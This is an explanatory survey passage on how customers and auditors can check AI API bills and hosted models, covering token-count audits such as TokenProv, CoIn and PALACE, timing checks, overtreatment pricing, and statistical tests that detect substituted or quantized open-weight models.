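A customer of an open-weight host can run this audit with a reference copy of the model. In simulation, the test also worked when the provider ran a quantized model and the auditor used the full-precision version. Customers can apply it to prompts and answers they saved earlier, so a provider that becomes honest when it learns of an audit can still be caught. With a closed model, the developer would have to give the auditor access to the probabilities. Artola Velasco and colleagues suggest that regulators could require this, and cite a provision of the EU's AI Act that gives authorities access to the source code of high-risk systems in some circumstances.

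The simulated providers' models were told to answer briefly, and the test may work less well on long text. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to honest counts from four public datasets of reasoning about code, mathematics and other subjects. The estimator mostly overestimated the number of tokens, especially for code, so the deviations were mostly negative and M drifted down, away from the threshold. Hoque and colleagues attribute this to a systematic bias in the estimator, which seems to contradict the proof that it is right on average. The discrepancy may arise because the proof assumes the auditor uses the model that wrote the text, while the text in public datasets may come from other models.

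Whatever its cause, the error makes false alarms even rarer, but it also lets the provider add some tokens without raising M. A provider that knows the test can exploit this, as it can with other published token audits. Long text may also slow detection by lowering the maximum λ. If honest deviations can be as low as −100 tokens, λ cannot exceed 0.01, and the auditor would need at least 300 responses to detect one extra token per response.

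### What one auditor found on real invoices

The evidence from real invoices comes from simple reconciliation rather than a statistical audit. The Information's article "Anthropic Customers Find Errant Charges, Auditing Startup Says" covered a review by Vaudit, a start-up that audits AI bills. According to Outlook Business, which relayed the report, Vaudit examined $34 million of invoices from 60 companies and estimated that $1.7 million, or 5%, was overcharged. Panasonic, HP and Honda were among the companies affected. Most of the problems involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and some involved OpenAI's bills. The providers denied systemic errors but reimbursed about 80% of the disputed fees.

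The refunds suggest that many of the complaints had some basis, since a provider has little reason to return money it can easily show it earned. But they are not admissions of fault, because a provider may also credit a large customer to avoid an argument. The 5% figure also doesn't apply to API customers in general, since companies may hire a bill auditor because they already suspect a problem.

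Vaudit also has a commercial interest in finding errors, because it charges 30% of the money it recovers. That would come to about $410,000 on refunds of 80% of $1.7 million. Its definition of a recoverable charge is broad. *AI Billing Reconciliation* (2026), an interview with Vaudit's head of product, calls the whole $1.7 million billing errors. But besides duplicate charges and charges during outages, Vaudit says it looks for retry loops and stuck agents. In those cases the customer's own software may have sent the requests and the provider may have done the work, so the customer wasted money but was not necessarily overcharged. The $1.7 million would be much more troubling if it came mainly from duplicate charges than from runaway software.

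The review compared the providers' bills with the providers' own usage records, not with an independent measurement. Vaudit says it checks charges from OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock against those companies' billing logs. It also advertises its own measurements, but its tracking code goes live only after an audit of the customer's previous 60 days, so it could not have measured that earlier usage. The findings are therefore evidence that invoices can be wrong even when the usage records are right. A provider that inflated the hidden reasoning count in its usage records would have passed this check.

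### Signed receipts for every call

A bill is harder to reconcile when an AI agent makes the calls instead of the customer. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, and it determines the number of calls as it runs. It may send them through a relay that selects the provider. The customer then receives one answer and one total for work that could have involved dozens of calls.

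*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how a bill can be false even if it contains only genuine receipts. Suppose an agent makes two calls, one costing $0.05 and the other $0.20. The relay leaves out the receipt for the cheaper call and lists the other twice, so the customer pays $0.40 instead of $0.25. An auditor who checked only the signatures and the arithmetic would accept the bill, because every signature is valid and the listed charges add up.

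Their protocol, TokenProv, prevents this by giving every call its own identifier and tracking it from the customer's authorization to the final bill:

1. The customer signs an authorization that lists the permitted models and providers and sets limits on calls, tokens and spending.
2. When the agent passes a call to the relay, both sign a record of the handoff. The relay and the provider do the same when the provider accepts the call.
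3. The provider signs a receipt with the token usage and the charge.
4. The auditor checks that each accepted call has exactly one receipt on the bill, then recalculates the total.

A duplicate receipt fails the last check because two receipts share an identifier. An omitted call also fails if the auditor has seen the record of its acceptance. The provider keeps a copy of that record and can send it directly to the auditor, so the relay cannot hide the call just by leaving it off the bill.

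Du and colleagues tested TokenProv with five open-weight models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. It added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing while each request ran, or about 7 to 8 milliseconds for each of the request's eight model calls. With the smallest model, a request took around 19 seconds, and the added time was well below the normal variation between runs. Further checks and record keeping after the calls brought the total added time for that model to 152 milliseconds. The evidence took up about 140 kilobytes per request, or 140 gigabytes for a million requests.

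The researchers also attacked the system with false bills that carried valid signatures. A baseline that checked each record only on its own accepted the first false bill in all 100 trials, whereas TokenProv rejected all 1,600 it received. Another baseline, which also matched handoffs to receipts, did as well as TokenProv. This suggests that matching provides most of the protection against these attacks, and a relay and its providers could adopt it without the rest of the protocol.

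TokenProv depends on at least one honest party keeping the relevant record. When the agent software and the relay concealed a call together, the auditor accepted the bill in all 500 trials. It did the same when the agent software, the relay and the provider all agreed on a false account. The protocol also does not check whether a call was necessary, so an agent can stay within the customer's limits and still make redundant calls.

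A signature on a receipt proves who issued the token count and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the count is true. A provider whose model generated 8,000 reasoning tokens could sign a receipt for 10,000, and every identifier, signature and total would still match. The full design adds hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof to connect the token count to the model's computation, but the tests that produced the 54 to 66 milliseconds used signed receipts alone. Du and colleagues timed some cryptographic proofs separately, but those covered the calculation of the charge, not the running of the model.

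## Judging a reasoning-token count without seeing the reasoning

Even with signed receipts, customers can't count the reasoning tokens themselves because the text is hidden. They can still test whether the reported counts follow the patterns expected of accurate ones, using only their own requests and a clock. An outside auditor can check more if the provider shares some evidence about the hidden text, and researchers have proposed two such audits, CoIn and PALACE. All of these methods judge whether a count is plausible but can't prove that it is correct.

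### Repeating the same request

The simplest check is to send one prompt many times and compare the reported counts. The counts will differ even if the provider is honest, and most providers' APIs do not let customers control the randomness. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran every combination of model, method and task 30 times and reports costs as distributions instead of single figures. Agents vary even more. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which identical runs differed by up to a factor of 30. In its own coding experiments, the spread in cost grew almost in proportion to the average, so the most expensive tasks are also the hardest to check.

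A customer can learn very little from a single high count, but can learn more from a lasting change in the average. Suppose a customer sends the same test prompt every month, and the standard deviation of the count is half its mean. To have an 80% chance of noticing a 25% rise in the mean, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the customer needs about 63 calls before the rise and 63 after. At $0.174 per call, as in the earlier example, that costs about $22. Detecting a 5% rise takes 25 times as many calls and costs about $550.

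This comparison only detects changes in the counts, so it will miss a provider that has inflated them from the start. It may also flag an honest provider that updates its model.

### Varying the difficulty and the effort

Customers can also send tasks of known difficulty and check that harder ones use more reasoning tokens. *OckBench* (2025) found that token use generally rose as the share of correct answers fell across nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models. On problems that the models almost never solved, token use was often large and varied widely, so a customer's test set should leave these out and range from easy to moderately hard.

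The tasks should also be new to the model. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 two problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, at low effort. The model answered each with about 10 billed output tokens, too few to contain any hidden reasoning. The problems in the same positions in the 2026 contest took 755 and 1,627 tokens, although the visible answers were still short. The model had probably seen the older problems in training. A customer who used them as the hard end of a scale would have measured almost no reasoning there.

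Raising the effort setting should raise the reasoning-token count. In a comparison on five problems, Moon found that GPT-5.4-mini cost about $0.010 per call at low effort and $0.041 at high. Customers should always state the setting, because the default is medium on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and high on Claude Fable 5.

A reasoning-token count that doesn't change with the reasoning setting may have an innocent explanation. *TimeStampEval* (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, large reasoning budgets for a text-search task, but the model typically used only 600 to 850 tokens because the budget was a ceiling and the task did not need more. Token counts can even be higher without reasoning. According to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a version of Grok 4.20 without reasoning produced 870,000 output tokens on one benchmark, while the version with reasoning produced 48,000. The likely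 cause was a malfunction, such as an endless loop.

Moon's main experiment shows that even a careful test can leave a lot of ambiguity. Sonnet 5 attempted each of 30 problems from the 2026 contest ten times, five with effort set to high and five with the setting left out. Anthropic's documentation says high is the default, so the two kinds of request should have cost the same. Requests that stated the setting cost $0.080 on average and the others cost $0.070, with a 95% interval for the difference of $0.002 to $0.020. Accuracy differed by 1.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

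The 15% gap in cost might reflect an undocumented effect of the setting, chance (there were only 30 problems), or the order of the requests, since the stated version went first in every pair. Nothing about the gap suggests dishonesty, but a customer who found the same gap between two months' bills, or between two relays selling the same model, might well have taken it for token inflation.

### Checking the count against the clock

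A model needs time to generate tokens, so the customer can divide the reported count by the time it took:

implied speed = reported reasoning tokens ÷ seconds before the visible answer begins

Suppose a provider reports 30,000 reasoning tokens and the answer begins after 60 seconds. The model would have had to generate 500 reasoning tokens a second. If the visible answer then arrives at 80 tokens a second, the customer has reason to be suspicious, because at that speed the reasoning would have taken more than six minutes.

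The difference has several possible innocent explanations. The service may pursue several lines of reasoning at once and bill for all of them, and six or seven running in parallel at 80 tokens a second each would account for the whole difference. It may also speed up generation by having a small model draft several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks together. This works best on predictable text, so reasoning and answer may run at different speeds. Safety filters or the network may also slow the visible answer, in which case the model generates text faster than 80 tokens a second.

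A slow response does not show that the reported count is accurate, since the request may have spent most of the time waiting in a queue. Moderate inflation is also hard to detect from response time. If the model generates 8,000 tokens at 80 a second and the provider reports 10,000, the implied speed is 100 tokens a second, which a lighter server load could also produce.

Timing is therefore only a plausibility check, since it has no established false-alarm rate or statistical power. In their position paper, Sun and colleagues suggest using it only as a clue to whether a service really used a tool. Timing is most useful when the customer has a long record of the same service's speeds. A single request at six times the usual speed is reason to ask the provider about it, but only a consistent pattern would justify going further.

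### CoIn: committing to the hidden text

CoIn requires the provider's help. The provider commits itself to a particular hidden text, and the customer then picks small parts of it for a trusted third party, the auditor, to inspect. The procedure has five steps:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of equal length, such as 256 tokens.
2. It runs each block and each token through an embedding model that the auditor has chosen. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text. The token's embedding joined to its block's embedding forms the token's fingerprint.
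3. It converts each fingerprint into a hash, a short code that changes completely if the fingerprint changes at all. It then hashes the codes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one code is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the provider sends the final code, the root, to the auditor.
4. The customer selects some blocks at random and some tokens within each. The provider reveals their fingerprints, along with the neighboring hashes that the auditor needs to recalculate the root. If the result differs from the root the provider sent earlier, the fingerprint was not part of the original commitment.
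5. Two small neural networks score the selected material. One judges whether the sampled tokens belong in their block, and the other whether the block is relevant to the answer.

The tree is meant to stop a provider from just writing a larger number on the bill. A provider that claims 5,000 tokens needs a fingerprint for each of 5,000 positions, because it cannot predict which positions the customer will choose. The relevance scores are meant to catch a provider that fills the extra positions with junk.

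If both scores are high enough on average, the provider passes and the audit ends. Otherwise the customer keeps selecting blocks until the provider passes or no blocks remain. A provider that never passes is flagged, and the customer can ask it to justify the charge by disclosing the reasoning.

For example, a response with 4,096 reasoning tokens has 16 blocks of 256. By default, the customer first checks about 26 tokens (10%) in each of 5 blocks (30%). The tree has 4,096 codes at the bottom and half as many at each level above, so each proof needs 12 neighboring hashes to reach the root. The opening round requires 130 proofs and 1,560 hashes, or about 50 kilobytes, and reveals about 3% of the tokens.

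### How well CoIn works

Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025. The tests covered medicine, code, general questions and two sets of mathematics problems, one of which was not used to train the scoring networks. They padded the original reasoning with random tokens, tokens copied from it or similar to those in it, or passages from elsewhere, and measured how often CoIn detected the padding.

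The best average detection rate was 94.7%, when the provider added three padding tokens for every genuine one. Such a provider would bill 32,000 tokens for the 8,000 in the earlier example. When the provider forged 10% of the tokens, the detection rate was 40.1%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that CoIn is weak against small amounts of padding and argue that the provider then has less to gain. The gain is small on a single request, but an extra 800 tokens at $20 per million adds up to $16,000 over a million requests.

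If each audit has a 40.1% chance of catching the provider, five independent audits would catch it at least once 92% of the time. But honest responses can fail too. When each score was tested on its own, the block-relevance score was wrong for 12% of honest samples and the token score for 17%. The complete audit fails honest providers less often than these figures suggest, because a provider that fails on the opening blocks gets more chances. A customer should compare a provider's failure rate over many audits with the rate for text known to be honest.

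Raising the audit's passing score catches more padding but also fails more honest responses. Sun and colleagues tried two ways of combining the scores. A trained network caught padding better, while a simple rule based on averages passed more honest text and so kept more of it hidden.

Providers hide reasoning to prevent copying, so it matters how much of it CoIn exposes. With 256-token blocks and the simple rule, an honest response had 16.8 blocks and passed after 6.3 checks on average, so the auditor saw the embeddings of 38% of the blocks and fewer than 4% of the tokens. With 1,024-token blocks, the auditor made fewer checks, but the share of exposed blocks rose to 49%.

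The researchers also tried to reconstruct the hidden text from what an auditor would see. They gave a language model the question, the answer, the exposed tokens and related documents found using the embeddings. On 100 mathematics samples, the reconstructions were close to the original in meaning but shared little of its wording. A provider could reasonably feel reassured about verbatim copying but still worry about revealing its model's methods.

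### PALACE: predicting the length from the question and answer

PALACE needs less from the provider at the time of the audit. Wang and colleagues train a model to read a prompt and its answer and estimate the number of reasoning tokens behind the answer. The auditor compares this estimate with the reported count and flags the response if they differ too much. Customers can submit past requests, so the audit adds no API charges.

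The training data does have to come from the provider, which must release examples of prompts, reasoning and answers from its own model. Wang and colleagues begin with a small language model and teach it to estimate lengths in general. They then train it separately for each subject by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes estimates and receives a reward for each:

reward = 1 − |estimate − true count| / true count, or 0 if that is negative

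If the true count is 8,000 and the estimate is 6,000, the reward is 0.75. During an audit, a simple classifier identifies the subject of the prompt and selects the matching version of the model.

The table shows the results for a version with 1.5 billion parameters. As in the CoIn experiments, the reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1 and a related model, not from a commercial service with hidden reasoning.

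| Subject | Estimates within 33% of the true count | Average error per response | Error in the total over all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 88% | 18% | 5% |
| Mathematics | 64% | 36% | 7% |
| Code | 58% | 48% | 8% |
| Medicine | 60% | 34% | 17% |

The 88% for general questions is less impressive than it looks, because around 60% of the responses in that dataset used between 500 and 1,100 reasoning tokens. A crude predictor that used only the lengths of the prompt and the answer was right 68% of the time. In mathematics, where lengths vary much more, the crude predictor was right only 27% of the time, so reading the text clearly helps there.

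PALACE's estimates of the reasoning-token count are not accurate enough to judge a single response. If it estimates 8,000 tokens and the auditor allows a 33% margin, a reported count of 10,000 passes. In mathematics, 36% of its estimates missed the true count by more than that margin, so an auditor using it would raise many false alarms. A better model could reduce these errors but not eliminate them, because the length of the reasoning can vary between runs even when the prompt and the answer are the same.

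Totals are more promising because many of the individual errors cancel out. A 7% error in mathematics would still let a customer detect a 25% inflation. However, the crude predictor did even better on totals, with errors between 1% and 2% in all four subjects. Wang and colleagues say this is because it memorized the overall pattern of each dataset. An accurate total may therefore show mainly that the test questions resembled the training questions. A customer whose requests are harder than the examples the provider released would see a persistent gap between estimated and billed tokens even if every count were correct.

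### Why passing an audit does not prove the count

CoIn checks whether the provider has committed to text of the right length that looks relevant, and PALACE checks whether the count is typical for the question and answer. Neither counts the tokens that the model generated. The martingale audit of visible text checks whether reported counts agree on average with what the text would normally require. Honest counts should usually pass these checks, but false counts can pass too, because relevant text may not have come from the model during that request and a false count can still be typical.

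Hoque and colleagues use the term "proxy gap" for this difference between what an audit checks and what it is supposed to establish. The gap matters more because much of the evidence comes from the provider. In CoIn, the provider supplies the text behind the fingerprints. In PALACE, the provider writes the answers and releases the training data. Financial auditors also rely on a company's own books, but they can ask the company's bank to confirm the balance, while an auditor of hidden reasoning has no comparable independent source.

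In their 2026 study, Hoque and colleagues found that CoIn, PALACE and the martingale audit could all accept substantially inflated counts.

An imperfect audit is still useful against mistakes and crude fraud. A software fault that counts some tokens twice will not change in response to an audit, and a provider that pads carelessly may be caught. A failed audit is also informative if the auditor knows how often honest providers fail. Audits are less useful against a provider that understands the audit and wants to pass it, and the providers most willing to cheat have the most reason to learn how it works. An "audited" label is therefore no substitute for knowing what evidence the auditor saw and who supplied it.

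CoIn and PALACE also depend on cooperation from providers, which customers cannot compel. The training examples for PALACE include the reasoning itself, which providers are unwilling to reveal. In their position paper, Sun and colleagues suggest releasing prompts, outputs and usage statistics. That would protect the reasoning better, but the auditor would have to trust the statistics. Stronger evidence would have to come from something the provider does not control, such as protected hardware, a cryptographic proof or a third party that runs the model again.

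### Whether the reasoning was needed

Even a perfect count would not reveal overtreatment, because a provider can bill truthfully for reasoning that is not worth its price.

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two providers and a customer who values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. One provider can answer with little reasoning, which costs it $0.25 and gives 70% accuracy, or with a lot, which costs it $1 and gives 90% accuracy. It charges 25% more than its costs. The other provider is so much more expensive that the customer chooses this one either way.

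| | Little reasoning | A lot of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the accuracy to the customer | $1.40 | $1.80 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| Customer's gain | $1.09 | $0.55 |
| Provider's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |

The provider earns four times as much from the longer reasoning, and the customer gains half as much. All the tokens are real and the answers improve, but the improvement is worth less than it costs. In experiments with open-weight models, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that this kind of pricing made the market up to 19% less efficient than it could have been.

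The extra work can also be additional attempts at the same question. A model can answer a question several times and return the most common answer, and each attempt adds to the bill. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) treats unnecessary attempts as a form of overcharging and notes that even a few can raise the price substantially when each includes a long chain of reasoning. An audit of the token count would not detect this, because the model did generate every attempt.

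Reading the reasoning would not settle the question either. Sun and colleagues used a language model to check whether blocks that their relevance score had misjudged supported the answer. The model classified 36.7% of the genuine blocks among them as unsupportive. Some of these may have been useless, but a failed approach can also help a model by ruling something out. An auditor who treated every failed approach as waste would penalize ordinary problem solving.

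Researchers can measure the average benefit of reasoning. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) ran the same small model, Qwen-4B, with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1% and the average number of tokens from 1,943 to 8,728, or about 280 extra tokens for each percentage point. The average does not show which tokens produced the gain, or whether half of them would have produced most of it.

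There is one test for deliberately lengthened output, but it was designed for text the customer can see. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model already given a hidden instruction to write at length responds weakly to another one. The hidden instruction makes the model much less likely to stop at any given point, and a further request hardly lowers that chance. The auditor therefore sends each of 20 questions twice, once unchanged and once with a request for a longer answer. The test flags the service if the request makes the answer at least 60% longer for too few of the questions.

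In experiments on four open-weight models, the test raised an alarm 85% of the time on average, across providers that lengthened anywhere from none to all of their answers. The average false-alarm rate stayed below 2%, but one model's rate reached 7.3% with an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions a provider gives its model).

Chen and colleagues then tested 15 third-party services that sold access to OpenAI's models and flagged seven, though they stress that this does not prove manipulation. None of the four services offering the older GPT-4o-mini was flagged, compared with seven of the ten offering versions of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6. Six of the seven scored exactly the minimum for an alarm. Newer models may respond less to a request for more detail than the models used to set the threshold. They may also use hidden reasoning, which would violate the test's assumption that customers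 can see all the output they pay for. The test needs to be tried on honestly billed reasoning models before it is applied to hidden reasoning counts.

Customers can still measure the cost per correct answer by running a sample of their own tasks on several models or effort settings, marking the answers, and dividing the total cost of each run by the number of correct ones. In Moon's test, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of the 30 problems at about $0.025 per correct answer, and Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at about $0.216. A customer can use these figures to decide whether solving the last two problems is worth the higher price, without knowing how much of the reasoning either model could have skipped.

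## Testing an open-weight model against its published weights

Comparing models by cost per correct answer helps only if the service runs the model the customer chose. Customers of open-weight hosts can test this by generating responses from the published weights and comparing them with the host's. Running a reference copy can be expensive. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites the official guide for Kimi K2, a large open-weight model, which lists 16 high-end chips as the smallest setup for long inputs. A customer without that hardware can rent it for a few hours or use the developer's own API as the reference.

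### Why a model's name and its benchmark scores are weak evidence

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked models from four families questions such as "Who developed you?", 500 times each. The answers gave the family and the developer, but direct questions about size or precision got correct answers less than 5% of the time. A dishonest host can also tell the model to use another name. Models from three other families mostly complied when a system prompt told them they were Meta's Llama.

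Benchmarks often can't reveal that a host is running a cheaper version of a model, because the two versions score almost the same. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version 77.8%. On a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher, at 33.2% against 29.6%. The clearest loss was on a mathematics benchmark, where the smaller Llama-3-8B scored 20.4% and its 8-bit version 15.2%. With 1,000 questions and a score near 78%, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a customer would not notice most of these differences. Benchmark questions are also public, so a host can recognize them and send them to the real model.

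Cai and colleagues tried two other simple checks. First, they trained text classifiers to recognize a model by its style. Such classifiers had distinguished different models about 98% of the time in earlier work, but they were right only about half the time, no better than guessing, at distinguishing a model from its own 8-bit version. Second, the researchers set the models to choose the most probable token at every step, which should make the output repeatable. Across 100 prompts, the hosts' answers never exactly matched the local copy's, so a customer who treated every mismatch as fraud would have accused every host.

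### Framing the check as a hypothesis test

Since even honest answers differ, the customer has to compare distributions, meaning how often each possible response occurs. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference copy gives response y to prompt x, and let Q(y | x) be the same probability for the service. The honest hypothesis is

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the test.

The customer flags the service if its responses would be very unlikely under this hypothesis. If the result doesn't justify a flag, the provider may be honest, or the test may have too little power to detect a difference.

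The procedure is similar for all the tests below:

1. **State the claim.** Wu and colleagues list the model family, its version, its numerical precision, its serving settings and the behavior of the API. A text test covers only part of this and cannot tell which part changed.
2. **Choose prompts.** They should resemble the customer's own requests and allow many different answers. If every model answers "Paris", the prompt gives no information.
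3. **Fix the sampling settings.** Both sides need the same length limit, system prompt and temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens.
4. **Collect reference responses** from the published weights.
5. **Fix the false-alarm rate and the number of requests** before looking at the service's answers. A customer who keeps adding requests until the result looks suspicious will accuse honest hosts too often.
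6. **Collect the service's responses and compute the statistic**, a single number that measures how far they differ from the reference.
7. **Repeat the test** on other days and at other hours, because the host can change the model at any time.

Repeating the test also adds false alarms. A customer who tests monthly at a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of flagging an honest host at least once in a year. Lowering the rate to 0.4% per test cuts the yearly chance to about 5%, but each test then needs more requests to keep the same power.

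### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced this framing for AI services. Their test needs only text. It sends each prompt several times to both sides and measures the similarity of two responses to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, combines three averages:

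MMD = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the service's sample) − 2 · (average similarity between the two samples)

Suppose two reference responses match in 12 positions on average, two responses from the service match in 14, and a reference response and a service response match in 10. The statistic is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both sides ran the same model in the same way, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero.

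To judge whether 6 is large, the auditor pools the responses to each prompt, shuffles them, divides them into two new groups and recalculates the statistic. Repeating this 1,000 times shows what values occur when the division is random. If 20 of the 1,000 shuffles give 6 or more, the p-value is 0.02, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags the service.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on five models from the Llama and Mistral families, using 25 prompts made from Wikipedia fragments and an average of 10 responses per prompt from each side. The test had a median power of 77.4% against altered versions, which had lower precision or a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. When one model was swapped for another, the test caught the swap every time for most pairs, but only 75% of the time between Llama-3.1 70B and Llama-3.1 8B. This pair matters because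 a host selling the 70B model would save a lot by running the 8B model, which has about a ninth of the parameters.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 Llama endpoints from nine companies and flagged 11. The test had a 1% false-alarm rate, so chance would explain fewer than one of those flags. Some services differed from the published weights as much as a different model would have. Each audit cost less than $1. Both the models and the services have since changed, so these results are out of date. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and one of the researchers, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of that company. The paper discloses this and states that Together did not see the results before publication.

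The flags do not show why the services differed. Gao and colleagues accepted two versions of each model, one at 32 bits per number and one at 16, and flagged a service only if it differed from both. A host that runs the 16-bit version fails the 16-bit comparison at most 1% of the time, so it is wrongly flagged at most 1% of the time. This limit on false flags applies only to hosts that run one of those two versions.

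### The rank-based uniformity test

Model equality testing sends the same prompt about ten times, which a host could notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sending each prompt to the service only once. The reference copy answers the same prompt 100 times, and the auditor checks where the service's answer falls among those 100.

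This requires a score for each answer. At every position, the reference model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least probable. The auditor looks up the rank of the token in the answer, takes its logarithm, and averages the logarithms over the whole answer. An answer with many unlikely tokens gets a high score.

The auditor then calculates r, the share of reference answers that score lower than the service's answer, and breaks ties at random. If 30 of the 100 score lower, r is 0.30. For an honest service, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the values from many prompts should be spread evenly. If the service's model tends to choose tokens that the named model considers unlikely, they bunch up near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness:

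ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value of r. The sum compares each value with where it would fall if the values were evenly spread.

In their main experiments, Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that diverted from none to all of their requests to a quantized version. Each audit used 100 API calls, answers of up to 30 tokens and a 5% false-alarm rate. The table shows power averaged over all diversion rates.

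| Model | 4-bit, rank test | 4-bit, MMD test | 8-bit, rank test | 8-bit, MMD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The average power of 0.392 for 4-bit Gemma includes hosts that divert very few requests and are hard to catch, so it is not the detection rate for hosts that use the 4-bit version for every request. For 8-bit Gemma, the average power was 0.049, about the same as the false-alarm rate, so the test could not distinguish it from the original. Results also vary with the test prompts and the model's size. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a 4-bit version of a 4-billion-parameter model was detectable with every kind of prompt tried, whereas detection on smaller models depended on the prompt.

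Zhu and colleagues also tested live services, and flagged Llama-3.2-3B from the hosts Nebius and Novita in 96% and 99% of audits, compared with 9% for a local copy on a different type of chip. Mistral-7B from Hugging Face failed the MMD test every time but the rank test only 19% of the time. The service had dropped the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position and distorted the MMD test's position-by-position comparison. With the space restored, the MMD test flagged the service only 21% of the time. An auditor using model equality testing should therefore remove such differences before comparing answers.

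### Comparing log-probabilities

Text shows only which tokens the model chose. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens. If the reference gives a token a probability of 90% and the service gives it 80%, the log-probabilities are −0.105 and −0.223. A customer would need many samples to notice that difference from text alone, but can see it in the log-probabilities from one request.

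However, Cai and colleagues found that the numbers differed between software versions and between two types of Nvidia chip, even when the same model produced the same tokens. The auditor therefore has to allow for ordinary variation here too.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this by repeating a very small request. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the leading candidates. After several requests to each side, they average the values for each candidate and calculate

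S = (1/k) · Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where k is the number of candidates and aᵢ and bᵢ are the two sides' averages for candidate i. They then shuffle the requests between the two sides to find out how large S becomes by chance, as in model equality testing.

The sensitivity test used 58 altered versions of each of five small models, some of them barely changed. Each method's score reflects how well it separated altered models from unaltered ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probabilities scored 0.915 and model equality testing 0.670. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities and $146 with model equality testing.

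A benchmark did surprisingly well in the same comparison. Chauvin and colleagues compared accuracy question by question on 100 algebra questions from MMLU, and the method scored 0.878. It can distinguish two models that have the same total score but fail on different questions. It would cost $332 a year, and a host could still recognize the questions.

Log-probability tests are limited in practice because only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. The host could also forge these values, or return genuine ones only for requests that look like tests, and a one-letter prompt is easy to spot.

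The method is so sensitive that an honest host could also fail the test if the reference copy runs on different equipment. The experiments ran the original and altered models on the same software, so they do not measure how often an honest host with other software would fail. The method is better suited to comparing a service with its own past. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They cannot tell whether the host changed the model or only its equipment, and none of the four companies they contacted confirmed what had happened.

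### The many honest ways to run one model

Two honest hosts can produce different text from the same weights if they use different inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its output. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested five open-weight models on several engines, keeping the weights, prompts, chip and sampling settings the same. One small reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with the reference engine and 61.9% with another engine, Ollama. On science questions, the same model's output was on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter with Ollama. A customer who saw such a drop could easily suspect the host of using a cheaper model or shortening the reasoning.

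Pape and colleagues trace the differences to the engines' default settings, which a host can correct, and to the different shortcuts engines take in their arithmetic. A shortcut may change a token's probability only slightly, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. The chip can have a similar effect, as the log-probability measurements showed.

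Another source of variation is the chat template, the fixed set of markers that software places around the customer's message before the model reads it. Pape and colleagues applied the template themselves, because otherwise each engine might have used its own. A customer often cannot see which template a host uses. Hosts may also add a system prompt, which changes the wording of every answer. *AgentProv* (2026) proposes comparing which of several equivalent tools a model picks, because a system prompt is expected to affect that choice less than it affects wording.

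Serving a quantized model is also honest if the host discloses it. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services, does not penalize hosts that reveal lower precision in the product's name, for example with the label "FP8", which means 8-bit numbers. It penalizes services that use the original name but give materially different outputs without notice. An auditor should likewise compare a model openly sold as 8-bit with an 8-bit reference copy.

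The hypothesis that the host is honest therefore has to cover a set of legitimate deployments, which makes it a composite hypothesis. The auditor flags a service only if its responses are unlikely under every deployment in the set. A larger set protects more honest hosts from being wrongly flagged, but it can also let more substitutions go undetected, because some look like an unusual but legitimate configuration.

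### API-TAIL

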